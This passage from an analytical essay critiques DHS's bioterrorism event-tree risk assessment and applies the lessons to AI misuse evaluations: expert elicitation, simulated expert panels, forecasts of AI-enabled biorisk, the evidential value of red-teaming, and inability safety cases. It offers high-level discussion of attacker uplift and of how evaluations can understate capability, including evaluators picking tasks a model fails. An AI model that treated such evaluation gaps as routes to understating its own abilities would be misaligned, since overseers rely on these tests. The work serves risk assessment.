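| Correct | 1 / (1 − *p*) | 10 |

The committee thought that even the correct formula would be unrealistic, because the first attack would change every probability in the tree.

DHS admitted the mistake but said it had no effect, since it changed only the overall frequency of attacks and the results were all relative. This defence works if the error multiplied the risk of every agent by the same factor. In the committee's table of stages, though, the chance of repeat attacks depended on how often a terrorist group attacked. That frequency also affected the choice of target, which affected the choice of agent, so the error may not have cancelled out completely. DHS said the other alleged errors, about how the computer sampled from the experts' ranges, were misunderstandings. Outsiders can't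 settle that dispute without the classified documents.

The committee also thought the model was more detailed than the evidence supported, especially its equations for how disease spreads, which needed data that nobody had for many of the agents. DHS had a strong answer. It said that the committee had reviewed a model proposed for the 2008 update, and that the 2006 assessment had used such equations for only the six contagious agents.

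The tree itself had problems that the reply doesn't resolve. At 32 points in the tree, a terrorist group could choose among the 28 agents, so it needed 896 probabilities. DHS asked the experts for only one figure per agent, based on terrorists' "known preferences", and calculated the rest with formulas. Washburn worried that experts would interpret the phrase differently. The formulas then adjusted the figures for how lethal each agent was, which experts might already have considered. According to the National Academies chapter, three agents accounted for 80% of the estimated probability of being chosen, so a few uncertain opinions may have determined much of the ranking.

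### A ranking without a total

Before publishing the results, DHS normalised them by dividing each agent's risk by the total, so that the averages for all 28 agents added up to 1. If a jeweller expects to lose $60,000 a year to thieves who cut safes open, $30,000 to bribery and $10,000 to lock-picking, the normalised risks are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A new alarm that reduced all three losses by two thirds would leave those figures unchanged. Similarly, the committee pointed out that a biodefence programme that cut the expected harm from every agent by two thirds wouldn't have changed any of the results.

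The committee also complained that it couldn't check the results, because the assessment didn't give the total. DHS responded by quoting a passage that explained the method, but the passage identified the divisor without giving its value, so a reader still couldn't recover the original figures. DHS's better argument was that its White House customers had asked for relative risks. It added that removing the normalisation would take the "push of a button", and that a committee member had helped its staff design an improved relative measure for 2008.

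Relative risks may be enough to choose which agent to study first, but they can't help decide how much to spend on biodefence overall or whether last year's spending did any good. Ranking agents one at a time can also hide useful measures. Washburn notes that an action might work against all contagious diseases and still look unattractive because most of them rank low individually.

### Was the verdict too harsh?

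The committee unanimously wanted a better assessment. It advised that the existing one "should not be used as a basis for decision making" until DHS had corrected the faults, and that DHS shouldn't extend the method to chemical or radioactive weapons.

DHS found this hard to reconcile with the committee's interim report, which had called the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee explained that it had received the full assessment only after writing the interim report, but DHS said its records showed it had sent copies to two members and to the National Academies in October 2006. DHS also pointed to a simpler analysis it had run alongside the tree, which confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. That is some evidence that the ranking didn't depend on the tree's particular design, though the two analyses may agree because they share doubtful assumptions.

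Washburn took a position between the two. He agreed that the method didn't yet meet the White House's demand that it be rigorous and technically sound, but called the assessment "a remarkable accomplishment" given the size of the task and the time available.

DHS (2008) published its review with a letter from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who had asked seven experts for their opinions. Five agreed that event trees and probabilistic risk assessment are useful for studying terrorism. The other two had reservations about using them alone and wanted to add other methods. These opinions suggest that event trees have some place in terrorism research. They are much weaker support for the 2006 assessment, because the experts were commenting on the methods in general and weren't necessarily familiar with that assessment.

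Ezell and von Winterfeldt also wrote a technical note, which grew into *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, a 2010 paper with three more authors. They argued that people find it hard to judge the probability of a complicated event directly, so it helps to split the event into parts. They thought experts could judge relative probabilities more easily than absolute ones. To account for attackers who adapt, analysts could estimate probabilities for the present defences and re-estimate them whenever the defences changed. On this view, the same logic applies to terrorism and earthquakes, though the probabilities are harder to estimate for terrorism.

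In the safe example, their procedure would work if the experts realised that the steel plate would make thieves switch to picking the lock. But the experts would then be working out the thieves' response themselves instead of deriving it from the tree, and they would have to do so again for each defence the owner was considering.

### Attackers who know more than the analysts

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, dispute the claim that the logic is the same. Gerald Brown had served on the committee. Brown and Cox show that an estimate can be self-defeating if the attacker learns of it, because the attacker might avoid the attacks that the defender ranks as most likely, assuming the defender has prepared for them. An estimate can also be self-fulfilling if an unsure attacker copies whatever the defender's experts rank as most likely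 to succeed.

Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, recast here as a burglary, cutting has a 60% chance of working and picking a 30% chance. A successful thief takes $1 million. The owner can protect heavily against one method, which limits the loss from it to $100,000, or lightly against both, which limits the loss from either to $200,000. The thief cares only about getting in. The table shows the expected loss if the thief has to guess, and if the thief can first find out whether cutting would work.

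| Protection | Thief has to guess | Thief can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy, against cutting only | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Light, against both | $120,000 | $144,000 |

If the thief has to guess, he will always cut, so heavy protection against cutting is best. Light protection against both methods is better if he can find out, because he will then cut 60% of the time and otherwise try the lock. The owner's estimates of 60% and 30% are correct in both cases, but they aren't enough to choose the right protection.

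Past records can mislead in a similar way. In another of their examples, again recast as burglary, picking has succeeded in 46% of attempts and cutting in only 11%, so the lock looks like the weak point. But skilled thieves did most of the picking, and clumsy thieves did nearly all the cutting. Within each group, cutting worked about twice as often:

| Thieves | Success at picking | Success at cutting |
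|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Clumsy | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

An owner who fitted a better lock would push skilled thieves towards the method that suits them best.

Ezell objected that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that other methods would work on a realistic scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They're right on both points, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the method goes wrong in practice or how much damage the errors do. Ezell's doubt about scale also applies to Brown and Cox's own proposals.

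### Making the choice a result

The committee described three alternatives. All of them calculate what the attacker would do from the attacker's goals and the state of the defences.

- A decision model keeps the tree but separates choices from chance. The attacker takes the most rewarding branch at each choice, while probabilities still govern uncertain events, such as whether an attempt to acquire something succeeds.
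- A three-level model has the defender invest first. The attacker sees the investments and picks the best attack against them, and the defender then responds with whatever those investments have made available. The model searches for the investments that leave the defender best off at the end.
- A game-theoretic model treats attacker and defender as players who each anticipate the other, and lets the consequences vary at random.

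Any of these would have predicted that thieves would switch to picking the lock once the owner fitted the steel plate. An attack tree that uses Schneier's cost rule would have predicted it too, because under that rule the thief always takes the cheapest route. In this respect, the simple tree for a safe was better than the 17-stage tree for bioterrorism.

DHS mainly criticised the alternatives for assuming too clever an attacker. In them, terrorists choose the most harmful attack, which even the US government can't always predict after years of work on computer models. A realistic model would have to include what terrorists believe about the consequences, and intelligence agencies know even less about that than about what terrorists do. The committee accepted that its approach would give a conservative estimate of risk, and said it wasn't trying to predict what terrorists would do. The results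 are therefore better suited to testing defences than to forecasting attacks.

Brown and Cox recommend a way to decide without settling on one set of probabilities. The defender lists the probabilities the attacker might be acting on and picks the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. In the first burglary example, the worst expected loss is $180,000 with heavy protection and $144,000 with light protection, so an owner who doesn't know what the thief can find out should choose light protection. This caution costs the owner an extra $60,000 in expected losses if the thief turns out to be guessing.

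### What became of the assessment

DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008) to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions of its risk assessment. The 2008 edition added economic and agricultural effects, but Parnell and colleagues thought none of its changes altered the committee's findings. The committee had advised against extending the method, but DHS was also preparing a combined assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as a second presidential directive required.

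The assessments seem to have had a limited effect on planning. According to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 of them since 2004. Of 12 plans for responding to such attacks, only two drew on the assessments directly. Officials said another seven had used them indirectly but couldn't document it. For two of the remaining three, officials said they hadn't known the assessments existed. DHS agreed to write guidance on when to use the assessments, but put that work on indefinite hold in 2016.

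DHS did use the bioterrorism assessment to plan research. According to a later GAO report, it used the assessment to look for gaps in knowledge, giving priority to agents that had a large effect on the estimated consequences and about which little was certain. As a result, DHS had updated its data on eight agents since 2010. This use is more modest than ranking threats and easier to defend, because the model can show which missing facts would change the ranking most even if the ranking is wrong.

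### Which objections apply to AI evaluations

Most AI evaluators who break a goal into steps use the breakdown to decide what to test and never calculate a total risk, so several of the committee's objections don't apply to them.

| Objection | Tree used only to organise tests | Tree that yields a risk figure |
|---|---|---|
| It treats attackers' choices as chance | Applies in part | Applies |
| It uses ranges where single probabilities would do | Doesn't apply | Applies if only the average matters |
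| It contains mathematical errors | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| It has more detail than the data support | Applies in part | Applies |
| Nobody can check its normalised results | Doesn't apply | Applies if it reports only relative risks |

Evaluators can list tests without estimating how often attackers will choose each route, but with limited time they have to decide which routes to test first. If they skip the unpopular ones, they assume, as DHS did, that attackers will keep choosing as they do now. A route may be unpopular only because it is difficult, and an AI model could make it easier. People also respond to safeguards. When Claude refused prompts, the operators of the life sciences platform sent them to more permissive models.

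Even when a tree yields a figure, it can understate uplift if it holds attackers' choices fixed. In the example of the safe without its steel plate, thieves cut 80% of the time, pick the lock otherwise, and get in 58% of the time overall. If a new tool raises the chance of picking the lock from 50% to 90%, a tree with fixed choices gives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%, only slightly more than before. But once thieves notice how good the tool is, they'll all pick the lock and get in 90% of the time. SaferAI's cyber models partly allow for this by asking experts how AI would change the number of attackers in each scenario. The result still depends on how well the experts guess attackers' responses, as it did with DHS's intelligence analysts.

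Too much detail does less harm in a list of tests than in a calculation, because an unnecessary test wastes time but doesn't create false precision. The committee found some of the tree's divisions rather artificial and wanted to merge them, but it recognised that the FBI and other agencies might need the finer stages, since each could correspond to a technical capability that investigators can look for. AI evaluators could similarly split a stage only if they can test the parts separately and would act differently depending on the results.

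## How reliable are the judgments that fill a tree?

Like the DHS tree, an AI risk model that produces a numerical estimate depends on numbers from experts. Nobody can check most of those numbers, because the attacks haven't happened or the attackers don't publish their failures. Researchers can still test whether experts agree with each other, whether they notice planted mistakes, and how well they answer the few questions with known answers.

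### How SaferAI asks

For attacks without AI, SaferAI's team drafts the estimates from incident reports and crime statistics, and an outside expert reviews them. For the effect of AI there is little data, so the team turns to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numbers from specialists. It uses a version of the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues describe four stages:

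1. Each expert studies the whole model and makes private estimates, with written reasons.
2. The group discusses the points on which its members disagree most. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, probe their reasoning.
3. Each expert privately revises the estimates. They don't have to agree.
4. The team combines the revised estimates.

Each question names the hardest test task the assumed AI can do, meaning it succeeds more than nine times out of ten and mostly fails at anything harder. The experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then say how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. For example, an expert might put a thief's chance of picking a lock between 10% and 60%, with a best guess of 30% and 80% confidence in the range. The procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people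 tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. The model of ransomware attacks on small companies had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert made 50 estimates, twice. Murray and colleagues say a single attack scenario takes each expert up to a month of part-time work. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached accepted, which helps explain why people estimated only one of the nine scenarios. The estimates stay useful for longer than a trial of one AI model, because they are tied to test tasks and the team can apply them to a new model by looking up its score. Experts would probably be harder to find for biology, because fewer people know both biology and AI well.

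### Nine experts, and two panels

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the reference task got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly an artefact, because a probability can't go above 100%. AI can't triple the success rate of a step that already works 60% of the time, but it could triple the number of attackers.

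The team also checked whether experts knew when to be unsure. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. Some widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group, and others hardly did. This tests consistency rather than accuracy, because all nine experts could be wrong together.

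A few answers look like slips. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of their figure for attackers without it, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. With nine experts, one slip can noticeably move the average.

Estimates also depend on who is on the panel. In an earlier study by the same team, two panels estimated how likely criminals would be to develop working malware with the help of AI. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, calculate that the panels' averages were 16.6 percentage points apart, with one panel consistently lower. If one panel says 50% and the other 33%, using the higher estimate for this one step makes the expected harm about one and a half times as large.

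### Three planted errors

SaferAI's reviewer objected to all three falsified estimates in a set of twelve, but knew in advance that some of the numbers might be false. The table shows what the team changed.

| Step | Original estimate | Falsified estimate | Reviewer's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 90% | A little high |
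| Collecting files | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle |

The reviewer's comments on the three falsified estimates all point towards the original figures, which is encouraging. But the published log doesn't include any comments on the nine genuine estimates, so readers can't tell how many of those the reviewer also objected to. A reviewer who objected to nine of the twelve estimates at random would catch all three falsified ones 38% of the time.

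Even with no false alarms, three catches are very little evidence. A reviewer who noticed only 37% of such errors would still have about a 5% chance of catching all three. The test also involved one person and one scenario, and at least one of the errors was very large. The test doesn't show that a reviewer without a warning would notice an estimate of 50% that should have been 65%.

### Forecasts that met a result

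The best check on this kind of judgment comes from biology. Before Active Site had the results of its laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
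| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

Biosecurity experts came between the other two groups. The people who knew most about the laboratory work were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. Chance can't easily explain the error for the AI group, since a success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 people succeeding, and only four did.

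The institute concludes that forecasting skill may matter more than subject knowledge, though it warns against relying on one noisy result. The last column complicates that conclusion, because the virologists were worst at predicting success rates but came closest on uplift, which most developers' thresholds are about. The trial was too small to settle who was right about uplift, since all three implied ratios fall within its confidence interval. The results are still a reason for caution about filling a tree with specialists' estimates of what a novice could do.

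### Language models as experts

SaferAI used simulated experts because human panels are slow and expensive, and gave each one a different professional background. The simulated experts made lower estimates of quantities than the human experts did and agreed with each other more, and a second round of estimates didn't improve their answers. The human experts became less certain as the assumed AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen such an AI in use. The simulated experts showed no such pattern, and they sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI than for a less capable one. SaferAI's instructions should have ruled that out, because the more capable AI could do everything the other could.

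Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a set of hacking tasks and had a panel estimate it from the other agents' scores. The panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other scores. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tests, the panels did little better than chance, or worse, so their estimates had evidently relied on background information about the agents. The ranges the panels gave were much less reliable than their estimates, and contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

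Predicting a test score from similar test scores is much easier than predicting whether a criminal will succeed, so this is weak evidence about the estimates in an attack tree. In a repeat of a study of melting ice sheets, the panels had to extrapolate. Both models' median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human experts'. Nobody knows the answer yet, so the gap doesn't prove the models wrong.

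When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study, they also found that most of the simulated experts had misunderstood a question. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the ransom paid is $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by victims who pay, but these experts started from 30% × $550,000 = $165,000, the average over all victims. Once the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

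The figure of $165,000 is 70% below $550,000, which is also the largest shortfall SaferAI reported between its own simulated experts and people. This may be a coincidence, since SaferAI used a different model. But if the same misreading affected its estimates, some of their apparent caution came from a badly worded question.

Five simulated experts also aren't five independent opinions. In the first round, different characters played by the same model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart on average, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.8 points. After the panel had seen a summary of its members' views, the gap between characters shrank to 0.5 points and the gap between models stayed at 4.4. A team that wants a second opinion should therefore use a second model instead of inventing another character. (Fritz also worked on SaferAI's cyber study, so the two pieces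 of research aren't fully independent either.)

### How finely to split

SaferAI had to decide how small to make its steps. Small steps are easier to think about, and the team can match each one to a test of a narrow skill. They also show where an attack is most likely to fail. But splitting a step adds work and can leave out routes that a broad question would have covered.

Murray and colleagues raise a further problem, which is that experts may imagine different routes. Suppose two experts think a thief has a 16% chance of getting into a safe by learning the combination. One pictures bribing an employee, which is hard to arrange but almost certain to yield the right number. The other pictures a hidden microphone, which is easy to plant but usually records nothing clear. If the analyst splits the question into "making the arrangement" and "getting the right number", the answers might be:

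| | Making the arrangement | Getting the right number | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert (bribe) | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Second expert (microphone) | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Average of each column | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Averaging the experts' estimates for each step and then multiplying the averages gives 25%, although both experts put the overall probability at 16%. The 25% applies to a plan that neither expert had in mind, one that is easier to set up than the bribe and more reliable than the microphone. SaferAI avoids this error because each run of its simulation takes all its values from one expert, but that doesn't help if the same expert pictures a bribe at one step and a microphone at the next.

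Broad questions have a similar weakness. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of the modellers responds to a suggestion that they use fewer, broader steps. The modeller says experts already interpret very narrow questions differently, and with broad ones they might imagine quite different scenarios without anyone noticing. That's a fair point, but a broad question at least has a single outcome, so two experts who imagine different burglaries can still both be estimating how often burglars get in.

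More steps also mean more possible correlations between them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that a model with five factors has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten factors has 45. Most current models assume there are no correlations, which the paper says is rarely justified. But estimating them would give experts even more to do, and the modeller in the online discussion doubts that the gain would be worth the effort.

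SaferAI's compromise is to keep splitting steps until an expert can reasonably estimate each part, but to leave a step whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds. This seems sensible, but it makes the level of detail depend on what data exist, so a comparison between two scenarios may partly reflect differences in the available data.

### Does splitting improve judgment?

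Psychologists have studied this question using problems with known answers. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) compared direct estimates of a quantity with estimates people made by guessing its parts and multiplying them. Splitting the problem made estimates more accurate when the quantity was both extreme and very uncertain, but otherwise often made them less accurate.

Most people have little idea how many burglaries a country has each year, but they can roughly guess how many burglars there are and how often each one strikes. A locksmith who has watched hundreds of people try to pick a lock, however, probably knows the overall success rate better than the success rate of each movement of the pick. If the result carries over to AI misuse, splitting should help most with totals such as annual damage, and least with steps that experts have often seen succeed or fail.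 SaferAI's rule about leaving some steps whole fits this quite well. But the experiments used facts that someone could look up, so their results may not be a good guide to attacks that nobody has tried.

Splitting can also push estimates in a particular direction. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a "support", *s*, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A as opposed to B is

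*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

The claim is that support tends to grow when someone spells out what a description includes. Suppose "the thief forces the safe open" has a support of 30 and "the thief fails" has 70, so people give the thief a 30% chance. If "forces it open" becomes "picks the lock or cuts through the metal", each part might have a support of 25. The total of 50 against 70 raises the judged chance to 42%, although nothing about the safe has changed. In the car experiment, splitting a branch in two likewise made its problems seem more common.

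Support theory suggests that listing more alternatives under an OR node in an attack tree will probably raise experts' estimate of the danger. The increase might be a correction, if the experts had overlooked some of those alternatives, or an exaggeration, if they hadn't. The theory can't distinguish between the two, so an analyst can't assume that the more detailed estimate is better.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

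Splitting an event into stages that must all happen may have the opposite effect. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages and multiplying their probabilities. His main example is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of getting through each of six stages to the Republican nomination, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

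Yudkowsky blames three mistakes:

- People don't properly imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded. A candidate who has won four times against expectations is probably stronger than anyone thought, so later stages deserve higher probabilities.
- They forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome.
- They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, partly for fear of seeming overconfident.

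The last mistake compounds quickly in a long chain. If an attacker really has a 95% chance at each of ten steps, the attack works 60% of the time. An expert who cautiously estimates 85% for each step implies that it works 20% of the time.

Yudkowsky also attacked Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2016), replied that every probability in the estimate already assumed success at the earlier stages, and that there was only one plausible route to revival. He agreed that it's hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row and to adjust enough for it, which he called a real drawback of the method. But he thought two examples were too few to condemn it. He pointed out that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will get through each step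 towards a purchase, and do much better that way than by guessing the total.

Kaufman is right that the evidence for a general bias is thin. Unlikely things sometimes happen, so Trump's success doesn't prove that 2% was a bad estimate, and Yudkowsky allows that a low figure might have been reasonable at the start. But the comparison with businesses is weaker than it looks, because a shop can count how many customers reach each step. Its figures are therefore automatically conditional on the earlier steps, and it soon finds out if they are wrong. Someone estimating the stages of a biological attack has no such counts to keep the estimates conditional or to reveal errors quickly.

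SaferAI's method guards against some of these mistakes by including alternative techniques within some steps, leaving out steps that aren't essential, and having experts estimate conditional probabilities. But it can't ensure that experts adjust their estimates far enough, and it has no term for routes that nobody listed.

The bias can also make attacks look too easy. If a thief has ten independent ways into a safe and each works 1% of the time, the overall chance of success is about 10%. If an expert who is reluctant to give very low numbers rates each one at 3%, the estimate rises to about 26%. Avoiding extreme numbers therefore lowers the estimate for a chain and raises it for a set of unlikely alternatives, so a tree that contains both could be wrong in either direction.

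Uplift is less sensitive to errors than the total, because an error that shrinks the estimates with and without AI by the same factor cancels out of their ratio. But cautious experts may lower high probabilities more than they lower others. Suppose AI really raises the chance of success at each of ten steps from 80% to 95%, which makes the whole attack 5.6 times as likely to succeed. An expert who gives 75% and 85% instead implies an uplift of only 3.5 times.

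### Forecasting the outcome directly

Evaluators can avoid multiplication by asking directly how likely the final harm is. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities. The table shows the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

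| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

A direct forecast can account for routes that nobody has listed, and it doesn't depend on a tree's structure. But nobody can see how the experts reached their answers, and some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Their median risk estimate was slightly lower if half of all non-experts could make a virus than if an AI did well on a test, even though the first sounds far more dangerous. The gap is small enough to be noise, but it's surprising that the virus assumption didn't produce a much higher figure.

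It's also almost impossible to find out who was right. If the true risk is 1.5%, there is a 98.5% chance that 2028 will pass without such an epidemic, and that outcome would also fit a forecast of 0.3%. The forecasts that could be checked early did badly. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

Once that happened, the estimate of 1.5% should have become the relevant one. But when the institute later surveyed the 77 forecasters about the Active Site trial, their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after they learned that AI had helped novices less than they expected. The later survey used different people. It also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, but that should have raised the estimate, if anything. Either the first group overestimated how much the test mattered,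 or the second group underestimated it.

The forecasters also disagreed much more than the medians show. In the later survey's first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Their views moved much closer together after they saw the trial's result and each other's forecasts, though 30 of the 65 who answered again didn't change their estimate of the risk.

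## Which approach supports a more defensible conclusion?

Open-ended probing is enough to defend the conclusion that a model is dangerous, if others can reproduce the findings. The conclusion that a model is safe enough is easier to defend with a breakdown of the risk, because evaluators can show what they tested and why it matters. But developers often publish too little for anyone to check, and no one can prove that a breakdown is complete.

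### Five tests for an outsider

A conclusion can be right without being defensible, as when a jeweller guesses correctly that a safe is secure but can't tell an insurer why. The table lists five tests that an outsider could apply to a safety report, and how well each approach tends to do on them.

| Test | Attack tree or other breakdown | Open-ended probing |
|---|---|---|
| Does the report state a threat model? | Yes, though it may have gaps | Sometimes, as a topic or a role |
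| Can readers trace evidence to the threat model? | Yes, if each test belongs to a step | Only if testers keep good records |
| Did the evaluators fix the decision rule in advance? | Possible for each step, harder for the whole | Possible with a rating scale, but rare |
| Does the report state its uncertainty? | Possible, but only as good as the inputs | Possible for ratings, not for what nobody tried |
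| Does it disclose enough to check? | The upper levels, at least, are often safe to publish | Usually a summary |

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard from August 2025, turns most of these tests into a checklist. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard asks developers to report which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying ability, how many questions the evaluation had, how far the graders agreed, and which safeguards were active. It also asks what evidence would falsify the developers' conclusion and whether they registered those conditions in advance. Finally, it asks how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them.

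The standard grades how a test is reported rather than how good it is, so a developer could get full marks for an honest account of a poor test. It covers only benchmarks, with some preliminary guidance on uplift trials. Much of it would also suit red-teaming, since a developer could easily report the number of testers and their hours, instructions and disagreements.

Fixing the decision rule in advance matters because people argue more fairly about a threshold before they know the results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) makes this point about capability thresholds, and says disputes at the design stage are far less of a problem than disputes over the final assessment. Anthropic has moved the other way. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the April 2026 version of its policy no longer specifies which test results would show that a model has crossed a chemical or biological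 threshold, and instead calls for "a compelling argument" that the risk hasn't significantly increased. The change has some merit, since tests go out of date quickly and a fixed rule can't use evidence that nobody foresaw. But a developer that decides what counts as compelling after seeing the results can be accused of choosing a standard to fit them.

### Proving danger and proving safety

Showing that a model can do something takes one success that others can repeat. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if a testing procedure produces a false alarm 1% of the time, a reproduced success favours "the model can do it" over "the model can't" by 100 to 1. When failures are rare, a test that finds none hardly changes the odds.

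A model that gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts has only a 0.5% chance of giving none across 520 prompts, the size of a well-known test set. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 95%.

Kaur also shows how to derive a decision rule from how bad each kind of error would be. If a regulator thinks releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the model is dangerous, the test has to shift the odds by a factor of 100 to justify release. Shifting the odds that far between a harm rate of 1% and one of 0.5% takes 915 answers, all harmless. Between a rate of one in 10,000 and half that rate, it takes about 92,000.

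Kaur says that when harm is common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. Kaur is comparing two harm rates, not asking whether the model has an ability at all, so this is compatible with the rule that one success shows the ability exists. With 520 prompts, an evaluator would expect about five harmful answers at a rate of 1% and about three at 0.5%, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate.

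If an expert asks a model a hundred questions, each prompted by the last answer, Kaur counts them as one trial. One trial can still be strong evidence if the tester is good at telling dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose a locksmith can open 90% of weak safes and 10% of strong ones. If the locksmith fails to open a safe, the odds that it is weak fall by a factor of nine (0.9 / 0.1). If three such locksmiths all failed independently, the odds would fall by a factor of 729. But if a locksmith can open 90% of weak safes and 85% of strong ones, a failure reduces the odds by only a third.

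To know how reliably their testers find a dangerous capability, evaluators need what Kaur calls a positive control. They give the same testers a model known to have the capability and measure how often the testers find it. They also need to know how often the testers wrongly flag an acceptable model. Kaur says developers often build suitable reference models, but almost none report how often testers succeed with them. Reporting those results would make negative findings from probing much more defensible. It wouldn't fix shared blind spots, since three virologists with similar training may all overlook the same thing and so shouldn't be counted as three independent trials.

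The biosecurity researcher Luca Righetti appears to hold the opposite view of what passing and failing show. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that he thinks a model that fails a dangerous capability test is probably safe in that respect, whereas one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Both views can be right, because they suit different tests. If a test is easier than the real harmful task, a model that fails it almost certainly can't do the real task, but a model that passes may still be unable to. If the test is as hard as the real task, passing proves the danger, while failing proves much less.

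Most tests of single steps are easier than the real steps they stand in for. They are good for ruling out danger while models fail them. Once models start to pass, the tests can no longer rule out danger, and the developer needs a harder test or a different argument.

### Arguing that a model isn't able to do harm

An inability safety case is a structured argument that a model can't cause serious harm even with its safeguards off. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, published the standard example, for cyberattacks. The argument works downwards from a broad claim to test results:

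1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This is true if it poses none from conventional attacks and none from novel ones.
2. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each made up of an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
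3. For each risk model, the developer picks proxy tasks, such as hacking puzzles, and sets a pass mark based on how well different attackers do without the model.
4. The model scores below the pass mark, and the developer shows that the testers got the best out of it.

Each step also depends on a side-claim, such as that the list of risk models is complete or that the puzzles are a fair substitute for real attacks. The template marks known ways the argument could fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on.

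The result looks much like an attack tree seen from the defender's side. An attacker needs only one open route, so the defender has to show that every route is closed, and the attacker's OR node becomes the defender's AND node. If a case rests on five independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, there is a 59% chance that they all hold. Goemans and colleagues treat their claims as either true or false, and suggest adding probabilities in later work. If a claim is false, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, though the model may still be safe.

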